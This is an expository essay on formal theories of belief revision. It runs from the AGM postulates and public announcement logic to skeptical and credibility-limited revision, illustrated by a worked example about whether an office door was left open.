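# Belief revision with plausibility orderings

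## What happens when new information contradicts a belief

Belief revision is the change an agent makes when it accepts something new and gives up some of its old beliefs to stay consistent. The agent can be a person, a database or an institution. Theories of belief revision aim to describe how to make such changes rationally. The subject belongs to logic and formal epistemology, and it has roots in both computing and philosophy. Programmers needed procedures for updating databases when a new entry contradicted the stored ones, and philosophers, notably Isaac Levi and William Harper, spent the 1970s working out what a rational change of belief requires. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory now called AGM, after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had come to the subject by studying how legal codes change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia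 of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, AGM and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the field.

Plausibility orderings, which rank the ways things might be from most to least plausible, were added later to models of belief. The reason for adding them is easiest to see in the simplest model, which has no ranking.

### States, belief and knowledge

A state is a way things might be that settles every question under discussion. Much of the literature calls it a "possible world". An agent with limited information cannot tell which state is the actual one, so it considers several of them possible. The agent believes a sentence when the sentence is true in all of those states. The idea of defining belief in terms of the states an agent considers possible goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

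*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an interviewer and a candidate who have agreed to meet in a coffeehouse at noon, when traffic is unpredictable. Ten minutes beforehand, each knows whether he or she will be on time but not whether the other will. Each could be on time or late, so there are four states. Suppose both will be punctual. The interviewer then considers two states possible, one in which both are punctual and one in which only she is. She is punctual in both, so she knows she will be on time. The candidate is punctual in only one, so she does not know whether he will be. In both states, though, the candidate knows whether he will be on time, so the interviewer knows that he knows.

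A state also determines what people believe, so the set of states an agent considers possible can differ from one state to another. R(s) is the set the agent considers possible when s is the actual state. The agent believes φ in s exactly when φ is true in every state in R(s).

Knowledge is defined by the same clause as belief, but over a different set of states. An agent knows what is true in every state it has not ruled out. This set always includes the actual state, because knowledge never rules out the truth, whereas the set used for belief may leave out the actual state. For example, a passenger may consider possible only states in which her train is on time when it is actually half an hour late.

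The usual conditions on belief are called KD45, with one character for each condition. Under K, the agent believes whatever follows logically from its beliefs, and under D, it never believes a contradiction. Under 4, if the agent believes something, it believes that it does, and under 5, if it does not believe something, it believes that it does not.

Each of these conditions except K, which follows from the definition of belief, corresponds to a requirement on R(s). D requires R(s) to contain at least one state or, as *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* puts it, the agent always considers at least one world possible. Together, 4 and 5 require R(t) to equal R(s) for every t in R(s), so in every state the agent considers possible, it would consider the same states possible as it does now. S5, the logic of knowledge, adds the condition that whatever the agent knows is true. This requires R(s)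 to contain s itself, so R(s) is never empty and D, the consistency condition, holds automatically.

Nobody thinks that people meet these conditions, and Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call them idealisations. For example, an agent who satisfies K and knows today's date and the rules of the calendar already knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. They find 5 the most debatable. A reader who has never come across Moore's paradox does not know what it is, but she probably did not know that she lacked this knowledge until someone mentioned the name. Levi made the idealisation easier to accept by reading the model as a description of what an agent is committed to believing, rather than of the beliefs it has actually formed.

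### The open door

In an example from *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026), Alice believes that she locked her office before she left. Bob, whom she trusts, then tells her that the door was open. To see what happens to beliefs that Bob does not mention, we can add a laptop, which Alice believes is still in the office. This gives four possible states, since the door was either locked or open and the laptop is either in the office or gone.

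| State | Door | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | closed | inside |
| s2 | open | inside |
| s3 | closed | gone |
| s4 | open | gone |

Alice considers only s1 possible, whichever of the four states is actual, so she believes that the door was closed and that the laptop is inside. Her beliefs satisfy KD45 because the set of states she considers possible is nonempty and is the same at every state. If Bob is right, the actual state is s2 or s4, both of which she has ruled out, so her beliefs are not knowledge.

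The states describe a single moment, and Bob's report is about that same moment. News that the world has since changed follows a different logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine but not both. An agent who learns that there is a book on the table should conclude that there is no magazine, but one who learns that somebody has just put a book there should conclude nothing about the magazine. Bob is telling Alice that she was wrong, not that someone opened the door later.

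The simplest rule for taking in trusted information, which public announcement logic is based on, is to discard every state in which the information is false. This works well as long as the information is compatible with what the agent believes. If Alice had been unsure about the door but sure about the laptop, she would have considered s1 and s2 possible. Bob's report would have removed s1 and left s2, in which the door was open and the laptop is inside, so she would have learned about the door without giving up any belief.

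The same rule fails when Alice's set contains only s1. "The door was open" is true in s2 and s4 and false in s1 and s3, so the rule removes s1 and s3. This leaves her set empty, because the rule only removes states and cannot add s2 or s4.

Alice now considers no state possible, so she believes every statement. By definition, she believes φ if φ is true in every state she considers possible, which fails only if φ is false in one of those states. An empty set contains no such state, whatever φ is. She therefore believes that the door was open, that it was closed, that the laptop is inside, that it is gone, and that Bob never spoke to her. In Belardinelli and Zhang's version, which has no laptop and only two states, Alice ends up believing both that the door is open and that it is not. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, a study of the logic of lying, van Ditmarsch (2011) works through the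 same collapse for an agent who wrongly believes something and then hears the truth, and concludes that she "believes everything."

Alice's beliefs have become inconsistent, so condition D fails, but the four states and the logic are unaffected. In s2 and s4 the door is still open and not closed. True reports can cause this problem only for agents who can be mistaken. If an agent has knowledge in the S5 sense, the actual state is always in the agent's set, and a true report never removes it.

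The same point can be shown using sentences instead of states. Before she meets Bob, Alice believes that the door was closed. She therefore also believes the weaker sentences "the door was closed or the laptop is gone" and "the door was closed or the laptop is inside". If she then adds "the door was open" and keeps all her earlier beliefs, she must conclude both that the laptop is gone and that it is inside. The same argument works with any other sentence in place of the ones about the laptop, which is why a contradiction implies every sentence in classical logic.

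The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Alice can't accept a contradiction and restore consistency afterward if a logically closed set of sentences represents her beliefs. The only inconsistent set of that kind is the set of all sentences. If an astronomer with quite different opinions also accepts something that contradicts them, she and Alice now believe exactly the same things. No procedure that starts from their present beliefs can recover what Alice believed about her office or what the astronomer believed about the stars, so whatever protects the old beliefs has to act before the set becomes inconsistent.

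### Adding a belief and revising one's beliefs

AGM treats the two operations separately. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows from it. Each such K corresponds exactly to the set of states in which all its sentences are true, and the inconsistent K corresponds to the empty set.

Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and whatever then follows to K, and removes nothing. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes it as going ahead regardless of possible contradictions. Discarding Alice's only state was an expansion. Revision, written K∗p, also adds p, but removes as many other sentences as consistency requires. The Levi identity, a standard recipe for revision, first removes the negation of p from K (an operation called contraction) and then expands by p. Contraction must come first because expanding a K that contains the negation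 of p would produce a contradiction.

Four of the AGM postulates, the conditions that a rational revision has to meet, do most of the work when information and belief collide.

- Success: after revising by p, the agent believes p.
- Consistency: the revised beliefs are consistent, provided that p is not itself a contradiction.
- Inclusion: the revised beliefs contain nothing beyond what K + p contains.
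- Vacuity: if p does not contradict K, revising by p is the same as adding it.

Revision must meet four more requirements. The revised beliefs must contain everything that follows from them, and logically equivalent inputs must lead to the same result. The other two concern conjunctions. Together they mean that revising by "p and q" must give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q is compatible with the result of revising by p.

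Success limits Alice to the states in which the door was open, s2 and s4, and Consistency requires her to keep at least one of them. Inclusion excludes nothing here, because K + p is the set of all sentences, and Vacuity does not apply. Three outcomes remain. She may consider only s2 possible and go on believing that the laptop is inside, consider only s4 possible and conclude that it is gone, or consider both possible and suspend judgment about the laptop.

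Each outcome corresponds to a way of giving up some of her old beliefs. In s1 the door is closed and the laptop is inside, so Alice also believes "the door was closed if and only if the laptop is inside". That sentence and "the laptop is inside" together imply that the door was closed, so she cannot keep both. If she keeps the belief about the laptop and drops the link, she ends up in s2, and if she does the reverse, she ends up in s4. Dropping both leaves open whether the laptop is inside. Her beliefs alone don't settle which to drop, because they are an unordered list. Two people with exactly Alice's beliefs could hear the same report from Bob, revise without any logical error, and then disagree about the laptop.

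Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out another limit of the original theory. The sentences in K are about the world and never about the agent's own beliefs, so a revision can add "the door was open" but not "Bob told me that the door was open" or "I used to think otherwise". The theory therefore cannot represent the awareness of one's own beliefs that KD45 describes.

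### Three responses

When Bob speaks, Alice faces a choice before she gets to any question about the laptop. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of agent by how they respond to an announcement that contradicts their beliefs. He is writing about lying, but he notes that the difficulty arises with any information, true or false.

A credulous agent believes whatever it hears, even if its beliefs become inconsistent. An agent that van Ditmarsch calls skeptical accepts an announcement only if it is consistent with what the agent already believes, and otherwise ignores it. A revising agent accepts the announcement and gives up enough old beliefs to stay consistent. In the door example, the credulous Alice is left with no state she considers possible, the skeptical Alice keeps s1 and still believes that she locked the door, and the revising Alice moves to s2, s4 or both.

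The credulous agent gives up Consistency, the skeptical agent gives up Success, and the revising agent keeps both. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, call Success and Consistency the two pillars of AGM and think that a realistic theory may have to drop one of them. Their example is the news that one's five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. An agent might reasonably be confused by this until someone clears the matter up, which is their motivation for dropping Consistency. Or the agent might withhold belief until learning that the King had visited a local school. Camargo defends the postulates against such cases by arguing that AGM describes rational revision, so people who violate it are merely being irrational. That reply seems inadequate here, because not believing the story straight away looks sensible. The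 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic postulates for much the same reason.

Bob's report about the door is more ordinary news than lunch with a king. Alice trusts him, and doors do get left open. For such cases, van Ditmarsch finds that "going mad is too strong a response" and that never accepting contrary information is too weak. He also retells a scene from the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has yet told a lie. A customer with 300 dollars in his account tells the bank clerk that he has 800. She looks at her screen, decides that the records must be wrong, and pays him. He has cheated her, but her beliefs are consistent because she was more willing to doubt the records than the customer. Alice's single state, s1, gives her no such ranking. To revise her beliefs as the clerk does, she needs a plausibility order over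 the states she had left out, so that she can turn to the most plausible of them when s1 is ruled out.

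## The view that new information removes states

The rule that left Alice with no states comes from public announcement logic, a theory of what happens when everyone in a group openly receives information that is true and that nobody doubts. Van Benthem (2007), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, calls such information hard information. In his example, a card player puts the ace of spades on the table, and everyone else comes to know that nobody holds it any more. Jan Plaza published the logic in 1989, and Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently developed a closely related system in 1997. According to Herzig (2018), in *Dynamic epistemic logics*, hardly anyone noticed Plaza's paper for its first ten years.

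The logic does best on puzzles in which people learn from what others know and don't know. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) is Cheryl's Birthday. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates: May 15, 16 and 19, June 17 and 18, July 14 and 16, and August 14, 15 and 17. She whispers the month to Albert and the day to Bernard. Albert announces that he doesn't know her birthday, but knows that Bernard doesn't know it either. The 18th and the 19th each occur only once in the list, so Bernard would know the birthday if he had heard either. Albert could not rule this out if the month were May or June, so his announcement removes those five dates. Bernard then announces that he now knows, which removes July 14 and August 14, because he could not tell them apart. July 16, August 15 and August 17 remain. When Albert announces that he knows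 too, only July 16 is left, and nobody has had to give up a belief.

### The restricted model and the reduction law

A model consists of a set of states, a set R(s) of the states that each agent considers possible in each state s, and a record of which basic facts hold in which states. Announcing φ turns a model M into the restricted model M|φ:

- The states of M|φ are the states of M in which φ is true.
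- In each remaining state s, an agent considers possible those members of R(s) that remain.
- The basic facts in each remaining state are the same as before.

The formula [!φ]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". It holds in a state s if ψ is true in s according to M|φ, or if φ is false in s. The second case covers states in which the announcement cannot happen, since the logic allows only true announcements, which Van Ditmarsch compares to the revelations of a benevolent god.

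Writing Bψ for "the agent believes ψ", the central law of the logic is

[!φ]Bψ ↔ (φ → B[!φ]ψ).

The agent will believe ψ after φ is announced exactly when, if φ is true, she already believes that ψ would be true after the announcement. Van Benthem explains this by comparing the models before and after the announcement. In the new model, the agent considers possible only the states in R(s) where φ was true, and she believes ψ if it is true in all of them. At each of these states, [!φ]ψ is true in the old model exactly when ψ is true in the new one. If ψ is an ordinary fact about the world, announcements don't affect it, and the condition becomes φ → B(φ → ψ). The agent then comes to believe ψ on hearing φ exactly when, if φ is true, she already believed that ψ is true if φ is.

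Suppose an agent b does not know whether p. There are two states, one where p is true and one where it is false, and b considers both possible in either state. Now suppose p is true and b hears it announced. By the law, b will believe p afterward if b already believes "if p, then p", which is true in both states. b also believes p in the restricted model, because it contains only the state where p is true. The law also explains why the Alice who was unsure about the door but sure about the laptop keeps her belief about the laptop. She already believes "if the door was open, the laptop is inside", which is true in both s1 and s2.

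Similar laws cover basic facts, negations and conjunctions. By applying them repeatedly, one can rewrite any sentence about the effects of announcements as a sentence about what agents believe now. Van Benthem's slogan for this is that "the epistemic present contains the epistemic future". Since the axioms for belief without announcements already exist, adding these laws gives a complete set of axioms with little extra work. Announcements therefore add no expressive power, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Technical details of Public Announcement Logic*, some sentences become exponentially longer when rewritten without them.

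### Why S5 survives announcements and KD45 does not

In an S5 model, the states fall into groups, and in each state the agent considers possible exactly the states in that state's group. Removing states can shrink a group, but the remaining states stay grouped as before, so an S5 model stays S5 after any true announcement. Van Benthem gives a more general reason. The conditions that define S5 each apply to all states, all pairs of states or all triples of states, and any condition of this kind that holds throughout a model also holds throughout any part of it.

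Condition D requires R(s) to contain at least one state, and an announcement can remove every state in R(s). A KD45 model can therefore lose D after an announcement, though it keeps conditions 4 and 5.

Van Ditmarsch shows this with the same two states as in b's case. Whichever state is actual, an agent a considers possible only the one where p is true. This time p is false, so a wrongly believes p. The true announcement that p is false removes the only state she considered possible, and she ends up like Alice. Her case differs from b's only in that she did not consider the actual state possible.

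The reduction law gives the same result. If ψ is a contradiction, the law implies that a true announcement leads the agent to believe a contradiction exactly when she already believed the announcement was false.

### Removing links and keeping the states

Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's version can represent false announcements. A model can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each state to every state the agent considers possible there. Their version keeps all the states and deletes the arrows that point to states where φ is false. In every state s, including those where φ is false, the agent's new set contains the members of R(s) in which φ is true. Logicians often call this a believed public announcement. Both versions are in current use. *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators* (2026) defines them side by side, while *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*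 (2026) adopts Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's because one cannot ask what is true in a state that no longer exists.

Suppose p is false and someone whom b trusts completely announces p. Removing states would delete the actual state, so the model could no longer describe the actual situation. Removing links keeps both states, but in the actual state b now considers only the state where p is true possible, so he falsely believes p.

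Van Ditmarsch uses this version to model lies. By his law for lying, a trusting listener who hears a lie forms the beliefs that she expects a true announcement of the same sentence to produce. He also explains why removing states cannot model lies. If all of the agents' beliefs are correct, so that the model is S5, removing states leaves it S5 and the beliefs correct, but a successful lie has to make somebody believe something false.

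When the announcement is true, the two versions give the same beliefs. After link removal, every arrow from the actual state leads to a state where φ is true, and so does every arrow from those states. The states where φ is false are still in the model, but no chain of arrows from the actual state reaches them, so they don't affect anyone's beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. The reachable states are connected exactly as they are in M|φ.

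The second version doesn't help Alice, because she considered only s1 possible and Bob's report deletes the arrows to s1. The states where the door was open, s2 and s4, remain in the model, but no arrow leads to them. State removal preserves S5, but Herzig points out that link removal does not, because a state where φ is false loses the arrow to itself.

### Sentences that always make beliefs inconsistent

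Guillaume Aucher's *Perspectives on belief and change* (2008) gives the exact conditions under which new information leaves everyone's beliefs consistent. It uses event models, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced to cover private as well as public information. An event model lists the events that may just have happened, the condition under which each can happen, and the events that each agent considers possible. Updating a model of beliefs pairs each state with each event whose condition holds there. An agent considers one pair possible from another if she considered both its state and its event possible. A public announcement of φ is the simplest case, with a single event whose condition is φ.

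Aucher proves that everyone's beliefs are consistent throughout the updated model exactly when two conditions hold. First, some event can happen in some state. Second, in every state where an event can happen, each agent considers possible some state in which one of the events she has in mind could happen. For a public announcement of φ, this means that φ is true in some state and that every agent considers φ possible wherever it is true.

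This test can be too strict, because it includes states that have no bearing on what the agents actually believe. Aucher gives a second test that covers only the part of the model reachable from the actual state. It checks the agents' beliefs, then their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. In a finite model, it can stop at a depth equal to the number of states times the number of events.

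Sentences of the form "ψ, and agent i believes that ψ is false" fail the first test in every KD45 model. Suppose Bob tells Alice, "Your door was open, and you believe it was closed." This is true in both s2 and s4. Whenever it is true, Alice believes that the door was closed, so the first half is false in every state she considers possible. The whole sentence is then false in those states too, and accepting it leaves her with none. In *Consistency preservation and crazy formulas in BMS* (2008), Aucher calls a sentence a "crazy formula" if publicly announcing it makes at least one agent's beliefs inconsistent. By contrast, "the door was open and you don't know it" becomes false when announced, but an agent who was unsure about the door can accept it and still have consistent beliefs.

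Aucher thinks we should avoid events that make beliefs inconsistent in every situation, because they are counterintuitive. I doubt we should, since Bob's sentence is an ordinary way to correct someone.

 

### Whether the fault lies in the application

A defender of public announcement logic can reply that it is a theory of knowledge, and that Alice gets into trouble only because we have applied it to beliefs, which can be false. With S5 agents and true announcements, the trouble never arises. A proof by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2012), in *Some Truths Are Best Left Unsaid*, partly supports this reply. They add the laws of public announcement logic to a logic in which beliefs are consistent but can be false, and derive that beliefs cannot be false after all:

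1. By condition D, no agent believes a contradiction.
2. Whatever is a law remains true after any announcement, so no agent believes a contradiction after hearing that φ is false.
3. By the reduction law, an agent who believes φ would believe a contradiction after hearing that φ is false.
4. So if an agent believes φ, nobody can announce that φ is false.
5. Any true sentence can be announced, so φ must be true.

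The laws therefore fit only agents whose beliefs are true, if we also want those beliefs to be consistent. Restricting the logic to such agents is a problem because agents cannot tell whether they qualify. Alice considers only s1 possible, and all her beliefs are true in s1, so she believes that she is not mistaken about anything. We can see from outside the model that her belief about the door isn't knowledge, but she can't.

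Agents who start with no false beliefs can still end up with inconsistent ones, because true information can create false beliefs. In an example of Aucher's, neither Ann nor Bob knows how a coin has landed. A quizmaster privately and truthfully tells Bob that it is heads up. Ann believes that nothing has happened, so she now wrongly believes that Bob still doesn't know. If the quizmaster then publicly announces that Bob believes it is heads up, Ann's beliefs become inconsistent.

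The reply also depends on S5 being the right logic of knowledge. Philosophers such as Wolfgang Lenzen reject condition 5 and prefer a weaker logic, S4.2. In S4.2 whatever an agent knows is still true, but if she considers two states possible, there must be a further state that she would consider possible from both. Balbiani and colleagues show that an announcement can remove this further state. The agent's knowledge then stays consistent but no longer satisfies S4.2. The failure is thus wider than the reply allows, since it can affect any logic that requires certain states to exist, including some logics of knowledge.

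Another solution is to drop the consistency requirement and use K, which places no conditions on R(s) that an announcement could violate. Herzig objects that K is too weak to be a logic of belief, since it lets an agent hold contradictory beliefs. People may sometimes do so, but they try to restore consistency by revising their beliefs, and K doesn't represent this.

A third option is to limit which announcements can happen. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) requires φ to be true in the actual state and in some state that the agent considers possible, which keeps the model KD45. Balbiani and colleagues propose a general rule that allows an announcement only if the resulting model still obeys the chosen logic. For consistent belief, their rule amounts to Aucher's condition. It blocks the proof above, because some true sentences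 can no longer be announced. But it also implies that Bob cannot tell Alice that her door was open, when he plainly can. Herzig, who co-wrote the proposal, later wrote that it solves the technical problem but is intuitively somewhat unsatisfactory.

*A priori Belief Updates* (2023) instead lets agents' beliefs become inconsistent, and adds further updates with which the agents can recover by adjusting the assumptions they started with.

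### Taking an announcement back

Even when an announcement causes no inconsistency, its effect is permanent. Van Benthem points out that once an agent has learned p in this way, nothing can undo the belief, because the states where p is false have been removed. Ranking the states by plausibility beforehand does not change this if announcements still delete states, as they do in Demey's *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2018).

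Suppose Alice is unsure whether the door was open. Bob tells her it was, but an hour later he calls to say that he was thinking of a different office and hers was closed. In Plaza's version, only s2 and s4 are left after the first report. "The door was closed" is false in both, so the second report cannot happen. In Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's version it can happen, because s1 is still in the model. But no arrow leads to s1, so the second report leaves Alice with inconsistent beliefs.

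A law about successive announcements leads to the same conclusion. Announcing one fact and then another has the same effect as announcing both at once, so for Alice, Bob's report and his correction amount to announcing that the door was both open and closed. The law causes no problem for hard information, such as the ace of spades being on the table, because hard information never needs correcting. But Bob was only reporting what he thought he had seen, and Alice cannot accept his correction without the states that his first report removed.

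## The view that contradicting information should be rejected

Alice's trouble began when she accepted Bob's report. A skeptical agent, in van Ditmarsch's sense, would have ignored it, and many messages deserve to be ignored. Van Ditmarsch takes his title from a Brothers Grimm tale in which a crab chases a hare running at full speed and a cow lies on a roof. Listeners reject the story because it contradicts what they already believe about crabs and cows.

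If most of an agent's settled beliefs are true, most messages that contradict them are probably false, so a general rule of rejecting such messages usually avoids errors. This assumes that false beliefs are no more likely to be contradicted than true ones, which doesn't hold when the messages are corrections. Still, an agent who cannot tell corrections from made-up claims may do better by rejecting both.

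The other argument for refusing is about consistency. Steiner (2006), in *A system for consistency preserving belief change*, holds that a rational agent should never have inconsistent beliefs, whatever it hears. Because AGM allows an agent to accept a contradiction, Steiner thinks it suits human belief better than rational belief. Refusal is also simpler than revision, because Alice needs to know only which states she considers possible and never has to rank the states she has ruled out.

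### Accepting whatever one does not already disbelieve

Steiner's rule covers a message α sent to some or all people. A recipient who believes α is false considers the same states possible as before, while other recipients keep only the states in which α is true. To represent outsiders, who don't know that anything was said, Steiner makes two copies of every state, one for before the message and one for after it. Outsiders go on considering only the "before" copies possible.

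If an agent rejects information that contradicts her beliefs, no message can make her beliefs inconsistent. Suppose she is told α. If she doesn't believe that α is false, α is true in at least one state she considers possible, and that state remains. If she does believe that α is false, she keeps every state she considered possible. Conditions 4 and 5 also still hold, because an agent who is aware of her own beliefs would respond in the same way in every state she considers possible, so a KD45 model stays KD45.

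In Steiner's logic, a message can arrive whether it is true or false, so its laws do not begin with "if α is true". Writing [α]β for "β is true after the message α", the laws for what an agent believes afterward are:

- If she received the message and didn't believe that α was false: [α]Bβ ↔ B(α → [α]β).
- If she received it and did believe that α was false: [α]Bβ ↔ B[α]β.
- If she didn't receive it: [α]Bβ ↔ Bβ.

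As in public announcement logic, these laws make it possible to rewrite any sentence about messages as a sentence about present beliefs.

Steiner illustrates the rule with a game in which three players are each dealt one card from an ace and two queens. Each player sees only their own card. Player 1 has the ace and secretly tells player 2 that he doesn't. Player 2 holds a queen and cannot rule this out, so she believes the lie and concludes that player 3 has the ace. Player 1 himself rejects the message because he can see his own card. If player 2 had held the ace and player 1 had claimed to have it, she would not have believed him.

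The rule also deals with Aucher's crazy formulas. When Bob says, "Your door was open, and you believe it was closed," Alice believes that the first half is false, so she rejects the whole sentence. Her beliefs stay consistent, but she is still wrong about the door. Steiner proves that messages never make an agent give up a belief about plain facts. An agent can lose only beliefs about beliefs, such as the belief that she has no opinion about the door. Steiner therefore presented the system as the first part of a theory of revision, with a way of removing beliefs to follow.

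The rule also cannot repair beliefs that are already inconsistent. An agent with inconsistent beliefs believes everything, including that each new message is false, so she rejects every message and her beliefs stay inconsistent.

### A model of the skeptical agent

Barteld Kooi and Bryan Renne proposed a similar rule under the name "cautious update". Van Ditmarsch turns the idea into an event model. For a single agent and a message φ, the model has three events:

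| Event | When it can happen | What the agent thinks happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted truth | φ is true and the agent doesn't believe it is false | Accepted truth |
| Accepted falsehood | φ is false and the agent doesn't believe it is false | Accepted truth |
| Refused message | The agent believes that φ is false | Refused message |

Each event has its own law:

- [accepted truth]Bψ ↔ ((φ ∧ ¬B¬φ) → B[accepted truth]ψ)
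- [accepted falsehood]Bψ ↔ ((¬φ ∧ ¬B¬φ) → B[accepted truth]ψ)
- [refused message]Bψ ↔ (B¬φ → Bψ)

The second law is van Ditmarsch's law for lying, limited to messages that the agent doesn't already disbelieve. By the third law, an agent who refuses a message believes exactly what she believed before. Suppose Bob tells the original Alice, who considers only s1 possible, that the door was open. In all four states she believes that this is false, so only the third event can happen, and her beliefs stay the same. If she had considered both s1 and s2 possible, one of the first two events would have happened, depending on the actual state, and either way she would then have considered only s2 possible.

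The third law holds only when there is one agent. With two agents, one may accept a message that the other refuses, and van Ditmarsch's model then needs seven events. There are eight combinations of whether φ is true and whether each agent believes it is false. The two in which both agents refuse the message merge into one event, because neither learns anything from whether φ is true.

When there is more than one agent, an agent who rejects a message may still change her beliefs about what others believe. Suppose Alice believes that a door was closed and that Carol has no opinion about it. Bob tells them both that it was open. Alice rejects the report and still believes the door was closed, but she expects Carol to accept it, so she now believes that Carol is wrong.

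A message can also change the listener's beliefs about the speaker. In van Ditmarsch's model of one agent speaking to another, a listener who accepts a message takes the speaker to be sincere, while one who rejects it cannot tell whether the speaker is lying, honestly mistaken or bluffing (asserting something without having an opinion about it). In a riddle about numbers, a rejected lie gives the listener a clue to the liar's number. The speaker knows whether she is lying but may not know whether the listener believed her. Van Ditmarsch retells Steiner's story of a man who gets unwelcome news by telephone, shouts that the line is bad and hangs up. The caller cannot tell whether the man would have believed the news on a better line.

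### Credible sentences

The rules so far protect every belief equally, so Alice would reject the report that her door was open as firmly as a story about a crab outrunning a hare. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) allows some beliefs to be corrected but not others. It starts from the observation that real agents often reject what they are told, and it gives up Success while keeping as much of the rest of AGM as possible.

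In addition to her beliefs K and an AGM revision ∗, the agent has a set C of credible sentences. Credibility-limited revision, written K∘α, follows a simple rule:

- If α is in C, then K∘α = K∗α.
- If α is not in C, then K∘α = K.

The operation satisfies relative success instead of Success. This weaker condition requires the agent either to believe α afterward or to keep exactly her old beliefs.

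Hansson and colleagues consider several conditions on C, the set of credible sentences. If a sentence is credible, so is every sentence logically equivalent to it. Under single-sentence closure, whatever follows from one credible sentence is also credible. Under disjunctive completeness, "α or β" is credible only if at least one of α and β is. Element consistency excludes contradictions from C, and expansive credibility includes the negation of every sentence that the agent doesn't believe. Requiring that whatever follows from several credible sentences together be credible would be unreasonable, because "the door was open" and "the door was closed" may both be credible, but their conjunction can't be.

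Conditions on C correspond to conditions on the outcome. For example, element consistency guarantees that the agent's beliefs are always consistent. Expansive credibility guarantees Vacuity, so the agent simply adds any message compatible with her beliefs.

There are two other ways to describe the same operations if C meets the first four conditions and the agent starts with consistent beliefs. One uses a set of core beliefs, an idea that Hansson and colleagues adapt from David Makinson's screened revision. A sentence is credible unless the core beliefs imply that it is false. The other uses a set of credible states, and a sentence is credible if it is true in at least one of them.

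At one extreme of this theory, all of an agent's beliefs are core beliefs, and she accepts only messages compatible with them, as the skeptical agent does. At the other, only logical truths are core beliefs, and she revises by every consistent message, as AGM requires.

Between the extremes, Alice might treat "the laptop is inside" as a core belief but not "the door was closed". Her credible states are then s1 and s2. She accepts Bob's report that the door was open because it is true in s2, but she would reject a report that the laptop is gone. The rule alone does not guarantee that she ends up in s2, since an AGM revision might take her to s4, which she does not find credible. Hansson and colleagues therefore consider a further condition that allows only credible states in the outcome.

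Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, shows that if contradictions count as possible messages, credibility-limited revision does not include AGM revision as the special case in which everything is credible. He uses a version of the postulates from *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, by Booth, Fermé and colleagues, which requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent after every revision. No AGM revision meets these postulates, because Success has no exceptions and so an AGM agent must accept even a contradiction.

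If agents may also start with inconsistent beliefs, no operator meets all the postulates. An inconsistent agent who hears a contradiction must either accept it or keep her old beliefs, and either way her beliefs are inconsistent, which the consistency postulate forbids. Sauerwald drops that postulate and adds two others, which gives a wider class of operators that includes every AGM revision. This change matters mainly if the theory is meant to describe agents like the credulous Alice.

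### Accepting part of a message

An agent who uses a credible set accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so she rejects any message with an incredible part. Hansson and colleagues give an example in which an agent hears that Australia has a living dinosaur and also a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. She finds the dinosaur incredible and has no opinion about the tree. She rejects the whole message, so she still has no opinion about the tree. One of the AGM postulates for conjunctions would require her to believe that the tree exists. Hansson and colleagues conclude that the postulate is too strong here and restrict it to cases in which the agent accepts the first conjunct.

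Another response is to let her accept the part of the message about the tree and reject the part about the dinosaur. In selective revision, the agent replaces a message with a weaker sentence that she is willing to accept, and revises by that sentence instead. Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, apply the idea to news that the world has changed. In their example, someone tells a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup may be broken. If the robot had to accept every message in full, it would fill a broken cup, whereas if it rejected the whole message, it would leave the cup where it was. Aravanis and Koutras replace the instruction with a weaker one in the states where the cup is broken, so that the robot moves the cup without filling it.

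They also study a stricter version in which the replacement must be as informative as credibility allows. This doesn't always determine which part of a message to accept. Suppose Alice, who still treats "the laptop is inside" as a core belief, hears from Bob that the door was open and the laptop is gone. His message is true only in s4, which is not credible. She could replace it with "the door was open", which is true in s2 and s4, and move to s2. But Bob's message also implies "the door was closed if and only if the laptop is inside", which is true in s1 and s4. Since s1 is credible, she could accept this replacement instead and keep her beliefs unchanged. Neither replacement implies the other, so neither is more informative. Most people would choose "the door was open" because Bob said that, but his wording can't be recovered from the set of states in which his message is true.

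### When an explanation makes a claim acceptable

People often reject a claim at first and accept it once they hear more. In Booth and Varzinczak's example, the claim that a nephew had lunch with the King becomes believable once we learn that the King visited a school. Single-sentence closure rules this out, because it requires everything that follows from a credible sentence to be credible too. If "the nephew had lunch with the King and the King visited a school" is credible, then so is "the nephew had lunch with the King" on its own. Adding information could then make a credible claim incredible, but never the reverse.

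Booth and Varzinczak avoid this by guiding revision with an interval order, which gives each state a lower and an upper rank instead of a single rank. Lower numbers are more plausible. One state is more plausible than another only if its interval ends before the other's begins. If the intervals overlap, the agent treats the states as equally good. Two states that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. For example, a state with the interval 0 to 1 ties with one from 1 to 2, which ties with one from 2 to 3, but the first is more plausible than the last.

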